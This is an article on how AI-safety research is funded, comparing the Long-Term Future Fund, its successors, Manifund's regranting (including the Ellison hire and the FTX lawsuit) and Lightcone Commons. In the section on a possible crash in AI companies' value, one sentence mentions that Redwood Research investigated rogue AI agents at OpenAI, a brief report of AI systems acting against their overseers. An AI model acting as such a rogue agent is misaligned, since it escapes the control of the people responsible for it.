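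The critic proposed a written rubric that awards points for stated achievements, as American programmes for homeless people do. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications, but each manager decided what deserved a 3 or a 4. With a rubric, applicants would have known what to aim for and favouritism would have been harder. But a rubric might also have strengthened the bias towards legible work that Mowshowitz feared, because points are easiest to award for what outsiders can measure.

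Parikh values experience outside grantmaking. The fund relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations. Lawrence Chan, one of the nine people who wrote the 2024 report, had a day job at a group that tests AI models. Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with this work and find it hard to develop the convictions needed to back an overlooked idea. Coefficient Giving's staff say too few people are available to assess grants, but Parikh thinks spending billions of dollars well depends less on hours of evaluation than on people who notice underrated considerations and act on them quickly.

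Watine drew the opposite lesson from his first months in charge. He thinks part-timers bring useful expertise, but strategy, fundraising and prompt replies need someone's full attention. He cites EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, which went from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million after it gained full-time leadership. This shows that a full-time leader can raise more money, but not that the grants improved. The old fund's managers partly agreed with him. In *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, they wrote that relying entirely on part-timers made the fund less reliable and less able to plan or move quickly. Watine had worked in research, policy and grantmaking at the charity Innovations for Poverty Action, so EA Funds now has some of the experience that the critic found missing.

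Zhang's case for the fund was more about AI companies than about procedure. The companies pay for much of the technical research on AI safety, and Zhang fears that people who hope to work for them will hesitate to criticise them. Zhang also describes conflicts of interest at other large funders, whose donors or leaders have investments in these companies or friends who run them. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is an example. Zhang wanted at least one funder to support independent researchers, and hoped that governments would take over much of this role within three to five years. When asked, several managers said they could not give strong assurances that the fund would not do harm. Research that makes AI easier to control, for instance, may also make it more profitable and speed up its development.

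### What donors can use instead

Mowshowitz's 2025 entry repeated most of the 2024 entry but added advice at the end. He wrote that, because of the fund's relationship with EA Funds, donors should probably consider it only if they wanted both to fund AI risk work through a regranter and to strengthen the existing institutions of effective altruism. He did not share the second aim. If his condition was right for the old fund, it applies at least as strongly to the new one, which a full-time team runs from inside the Centre for Effective Altruism.

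The Transformative AI Fund usually gives between $10,000 and $150,000 and takes applications at any time. Lundin promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those rather than by its launch announcement. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can says it accepts donations for the fund but has not yet evaluated it and so does not recommend it.

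About $0.9 million of the old fund's remaining money went to start the new one. The managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had just started. Lightcone waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader replied that the more important conflict was over who gets the money, since in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

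Mowshowitz was more positive about the fund's spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which he lists under Thomas Larsen. It usually gives grants in the low six figures. He raised his confidence in it from "medium" in 2024 to "high" in 2025, after hearing about its plans privately. Other Recommenders also thought highly of Larsen's ability to judge projects. Larsen helped write both of the Long-Term Future Fund payout reports discussed here, so Mowshowitz probably rated that fund lower more because he was uneasy about its process and institutional ties than because he had a low opinion of its people.

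The spin-off is still active. Parikh names it as a funder of Lightcone Commons' first round, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers plan to keep making grants through it part-time. It is the closest replacement for donors who trusted the old committee, though they should ask which members now decide its grants.

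## Manifund and Lightcone Commons: trusting named individuals

Manifund gives individuals, called regranters, a budget each and lets them decide alone how to spend it, without having to persuade a panel or reach an average score. Manifund says it makes grants in days rather than weeks. Regranting is most like angel investing, in which people who know an industry put small sums into very young companies, but regranters fund charitable projects, usually with someone else's money.

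### Origins in a prediction market

Manifund began as an offshoot of Manifold, a prediction market company whose users bet on future events. Austin Chen co-founded Manifold and then set up Manifund, which he runs. According to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026), Manifold applied to the FTX Future Fund in March 2022 for $500,000 to start the charity. The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried ran until it went bankrupt that November.

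Manifund also took its method of giving budgets to individuals from the Future Fund, which pioneered it and considered it very promising for finding new people and projects. When Manifund launched its programme in 2023, it planned to allocate about $2 million in six months.

FTX sued Manifold in 2024 to recover $508,000, added the charity to the suit in July 2025, and has raised its claim to at least $1,508,000. Piancey reported that the case was still open in September 2026. The claim is more than two-thirds of Manifund's latest regranting budget, so a large donor should ask who would pay for a settlement.

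### How a grant gets paid

When choosing regranters, Manifund looks for "taste", "dealflow" (a steady supply of promising proposals) and "hustle", and it favours people whose earlier grants turned out well. Donors who give $50,000 or more can nominate regranters who share their values. Smaller donors can add to the budget of a regranter they trust, fund a project directly, or give to a general pool. According to Manifund's *Ways to give*, the pool funds new regranters and larger budgets for those with strong records, and up to 5% of it may cover running costs.

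Manifund checks each grant before paying it and can veto a grant for any reason, but it expects to defer to its regranters most of the time. It applies a stricter standard to projects in which a regranter has a role, such as adviser, and generally does not let regranters pay their own salaries. It publishes the names of the regranter and the recipient, the amount, a description of the project and the regranter's reasons. If a grant is unsuitable for publication, Manifund suggests other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed.

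One of Manifund's best-known grants went to Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus posted a proposal on Manifund's website, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, funded it from his regranting budget. According to Manifund, his money and endorsement led two other regranters, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, to contribute from their budgets. The grant totaled about $143,000 in August 2023. Manifund holds the money until a project asks to withdraw it, and does its check then.

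Manifund cites Timaeus as a success, but Mowshowitz notes that Timaeus is also part of the track record of Catalyze Impact, which helps new AI safety organisations get started. He adds that it is always difficult to know what would have happened otherwise.

Most of the grants are much smaller. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects by mid-2026, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. Neuronpedia, a tool for studying the inner workings of AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. Manifund picked these examples, so they show what a small grant can lead to but not how often it does.

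The 2025 programme ran from spring 2025 to mid-2026 and spent $2.0 million of its $2.1 million budget. A tenth of that went to the research group Forethought in a single $200,000 grant in February 2026. For the 2026 programme, Manifund hopes to raise $2 million and give each regranter $50,000, enough for 40 people. It has published a list of the regranters it would like, though some have not yet agreed to take part.

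The biggest change in 2026 is that Manifund wants regranters who are getting rich from working at AI companies to fund part of their own budgets. It says many of its best regranters have worked at these companies, and that they had good judgement but little cash until now. Manifund handles the payments and provides the legal status of a charity. For the part they fund themselves, the employees are ordinary donors rather than people entrusted with someone else's money, though they get help with paperwork, a supply of proposals, and other regranters to compare notes with.

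Manifund also plans to look for applicants instead of waiting for them. One idea is to build a database of everyone in AI safety and have language models identify who should apply.

### Crowdfunding and impact certificates

Regranting accounts for only about a quarter of the almost $20 million that Manifund has given out. Manifund also runs a crowdfunding site, much like Kickstarter, where people post proposals and any donor can contribute. A good reputation doesn't guarantee success there. Lightcone Infrastructure, Mowshowitz's top choice in 2025, set a goal of $1 million, and its Manifund page shows $82,005 raised.

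Manifund has also experimented with impact certificates, which are tradable claims on a project's good results. Suppose an investor pays $1,000 for a tenth of a project's certificate. If the project succeeds and a funder later buys the whole certificate for $30,000, the investor receives $3,000. If nobody buys it, the investor loses the $1,000. Investors therefore have a reason to look for projects that will seem valuable in hindsight, and funders pay only for results.

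The scheme depends on someone paying for past work, which Mowshowitz wishes more donors would do. In 2026 Manifund still listed these "impact markets" as one of its three ways of funding projects, but only regranting has a detailed public record.

### Friends, free riders and bad bets

Nathan Young suspects that the freewheeling regranting of 2022 is coming back. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked LessWrong readers what had gone wrong at the FTX Future Fund. Only Young and Chen had commented by the end of the first day. Their exchange is useful mainly because Chen runs a programme modelled on the Future Fund's regranting programme.

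Young had heard that groups of friends would perform for regranters, and that at least one regranter gave money to people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand and anonymous, but the temptation is real. Regranters are useful because they know people a committee has never heard of, and some of those people will be their friends. An outsider can't easily tell whether a grant to one of them reflects inside knowledge or favouritism.

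Manifund applies a stricter standard when a regranter is involved in a project, but being friends with the person running it may not count as involvement. Publishing both names helps only readers who already know that the two are friends. Young would like better reporting of conflicts of interest, and suggested prediction markets on whether evaluators at Lightcone Commons will fail to declare an important conflict.

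The Future Fund kept its regranters' names private so that their power over money would not distort their social lives. Chen said he respects that reasoning but suspects the secrecy didn't really work. Manifund chose to name its regranters, so everyone knows whom to pitch. Donors who delegate to avoid fundraisers, as Tallinn did, may be passing those fundraisers on to their regranter.

Regranters can also be tempted to wait for each other. If two of them like the same $20,000 project, each would prefer the other to pay, since that leaves them more money for projects that only they care about. If both hold out, the project gets nothing. Manifund's figures suggest that this is not a severe problem. Its regranters spent about 95% of the 2025 budget, and with 331 grants to 201 projects, many projects received more than one. The figures don't show how long the projects waited, though.

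The first grant to Timaeus attracted others. But when two regranters follow a third, a donor does not have three independent judgements to rely on. Mowshowitz warns about such information cascades, in which people copy each other's choices and add little knowledge of their own.

The most serious risk is that a harmful project needs only one supporter. Suppose 40 regranters consider it, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. An excellent but strange project that only 5% of regranters would appreciate has the same chance of being funded, whereas a committee that averages scores would probably reject it. Separate budgets therefore make both kinds of project more likely to get funding.

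Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether funding bad projects does more harm than missing good ones. Chen thinks the major errors in the FTX era were "errors of omission not commission", which would favour letting individuals act, but he gave no examples. A small budget limits how much money a regranter can waste, but it does little to prevent a cheap project from doing a lot of damage, such as research that helps AI companies move faster. The main safeguard against such projects is Manifund's veto.

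### Chen's own judgement

Chen runs the organisation that holds the veto, so his judgement matters too, and many people questioned it in September 2026. Chen and Carol (2026) revealed in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that "Carol", who had been working at Manifund for two months, was Caroline Ellison. She had run Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX, and had served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud.

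Chen wrote that he believes in redemption and that Manifund needs talented people. He said Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions worth tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said he felt indebted to the Future Fund, which gave Manifold its seed money and paid for the conference where he met his wife. He apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a minor deception, but still thought it had been the right choice.

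One commenter, Cate Hall, said the decision showed terrible judgement and would probably hurt other effective altruism organisations too. Another asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anyone else, since most of his reasons were personal. Piancey objected less to hiring someone with a conviction than to doing so while FTX was suing Manifund.

The question about other candidates is the most relevant to donors. Chen met someone he liked, trusted his impression and acted on it, which is also how he wants regranters to work. Manifund publishes its finances and source code, so outsiders can check much of what Ellison does. But donors couldn't take her role into account during the two months she used a pseudonym.

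Young also said that nobody had looked hard enough at the donors, a weakness that no check on grants can fix. Young thinks Coefficient Giving should have set money aside to investigate Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Young would welcome applications to Lightcone Commons from investigative journalists. The lawsuit against Manifund shows that even a well-chosen grant can cause trouble for a charity years later if the donor's money was obtained improperly.

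Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations against people in the field and publish its verdicts and reasons. It would be quicker and easier to use than the American courts. He was glad the Centre for Effective Altruism has a community health team but didn't think the team tries to do this job. Such a court might deter favouritism among regranters, although people would have to accept its authority voluntarily.

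### Mowshowitz's rating

Mowshowitz gave Manifund his "medium" confidence rating in 2025 and thought it could use $250,000 to $2 million. He told donors they would essentially be paying a team to keep building a website, try new ways of allocating money, and trust selected regranters. He considered this reasonable for people who don't otherwise know where to give, or who like the website and want to support it.

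He described the programme as a wisdom of crowds "of sorts". The qualification matters because crowds tend to be wise when someone combines many independent estimates, as Manifold's markets do, whereas Manifund's regranters make separate bets. A donor to the general pool therefore gets a mixture of individual judgements.

Anyone who adds a substantial sum to Mowshowitz's Manifund budget can give him general directions, such as to favour a particular cause. But he warned that he was short of time and would probably rely mostly on what he already knew. A donor who picks him therefore gets the views he formed at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he may not search much for small, overlooked projects.

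### What a crash would do

Chen wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* for a strategy summit in October 2026 and published it in November with comments from about five people he did not name. Its first question is about the risk that a crash in AI companies' value would cut off much of the field's funding.

The commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One had heard from Anthropic employees that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but didn't know whether to believe it. Another suggested that losing the money might be acceptable, because funding would be worth much less in such a world. One commenter said this might be because a crash probably means AI is much further from being able to improve itself. Chen thought this was probably right but pointed out that the crash might have another cause, such as the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor.

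Chen's example is a good reason not to rely on the reassuring view, because if politics caused the crash, AI could keep advancing while the money for AI safety disappeared. The loss would affect the field quickly. Stan reported that Redwood Research, which investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant and is one of the groups Coefficient Giving funds.

Manifund's plans for 2026 increase its own exposure. If an employee intends to fund a $50,000 budget by selling shares and the shares lose 80% of their value, only $10,000 is left. Employees can avoid this by selling and donating early. Their budgets also raise a question of independence, because some projects they consider will be critical of their employers.

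### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure started Lightcone Commons in 2026 as a platform where several funders can share evaluators and costs. It builds on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process. Individuals, charities and companies can apply. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, they need to give only what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that never applied.

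Funders at Lightcone Commons can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money. They can choose grants themselves or follow the portfolio of an evaluator they trust, and the software shows them exactly where their money would go. They can leave at any time. By contrast, a donor who backs a regranter at Manifund usually learns about the grants afterwards. However, a Lightcone Commons funder who reads every evaluation saves much less time by delegating.

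The platform is also meant to stop funders from waiting for each other. Lightcone Commons points out that charitable funders want to give last, so that they can save their money for causes nobody else supports, whereas investors want to buy into a good company first, while shares are cheap. When two funders want to support the same project, the platform divides the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The table shows an example with a $100,000 grant.

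| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Total giving in the round | $900,000 | $300,000 |
| Share of joint grants | 75% | 25% |
| Contribution to the grant | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Fees at 5% | $3,750 | $1,250 |

Of the $5,000 in fees, $3,000 goes to Lightcone Commons and $2,000 to evaluators.

Neither funder gains by paying last, but either could still gain by hiding its interest in a project. If B pretended not to care about the project, A would pay the full $100,000 and B would have $25,000 more for other things. The rule could also discourage donations. If A added $600,000 for a cause that B doesn't support, A's share of every joint grant would rise from 75% to 83%, so A might prefer to donate that money elsewhere. Lightcone Commons admits that the rule is imperfect but considers it good enough.

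Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders allocate to them, so one who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. This pays for time that volunteers might not have. It also rewards evaluators for convincing funders, long before anyone knows whether the grants worked. Funders can see evaluators' past records on the platform, which should help more as those records get longer.

Lightcone Commons has finished its first round, which the AI Risk Mitigation Fund helped to pay for, and published a report on the grants.

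In his letter of 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz focused his giving advice on Lightcone Commons, alongside some other top options. When he recommended Lightcone Infrastructure in 2025, he disclosed conflicts of interest, including long friendships with the people who run it. Those conflicts also apply to Lightcone Commons, its new platform.
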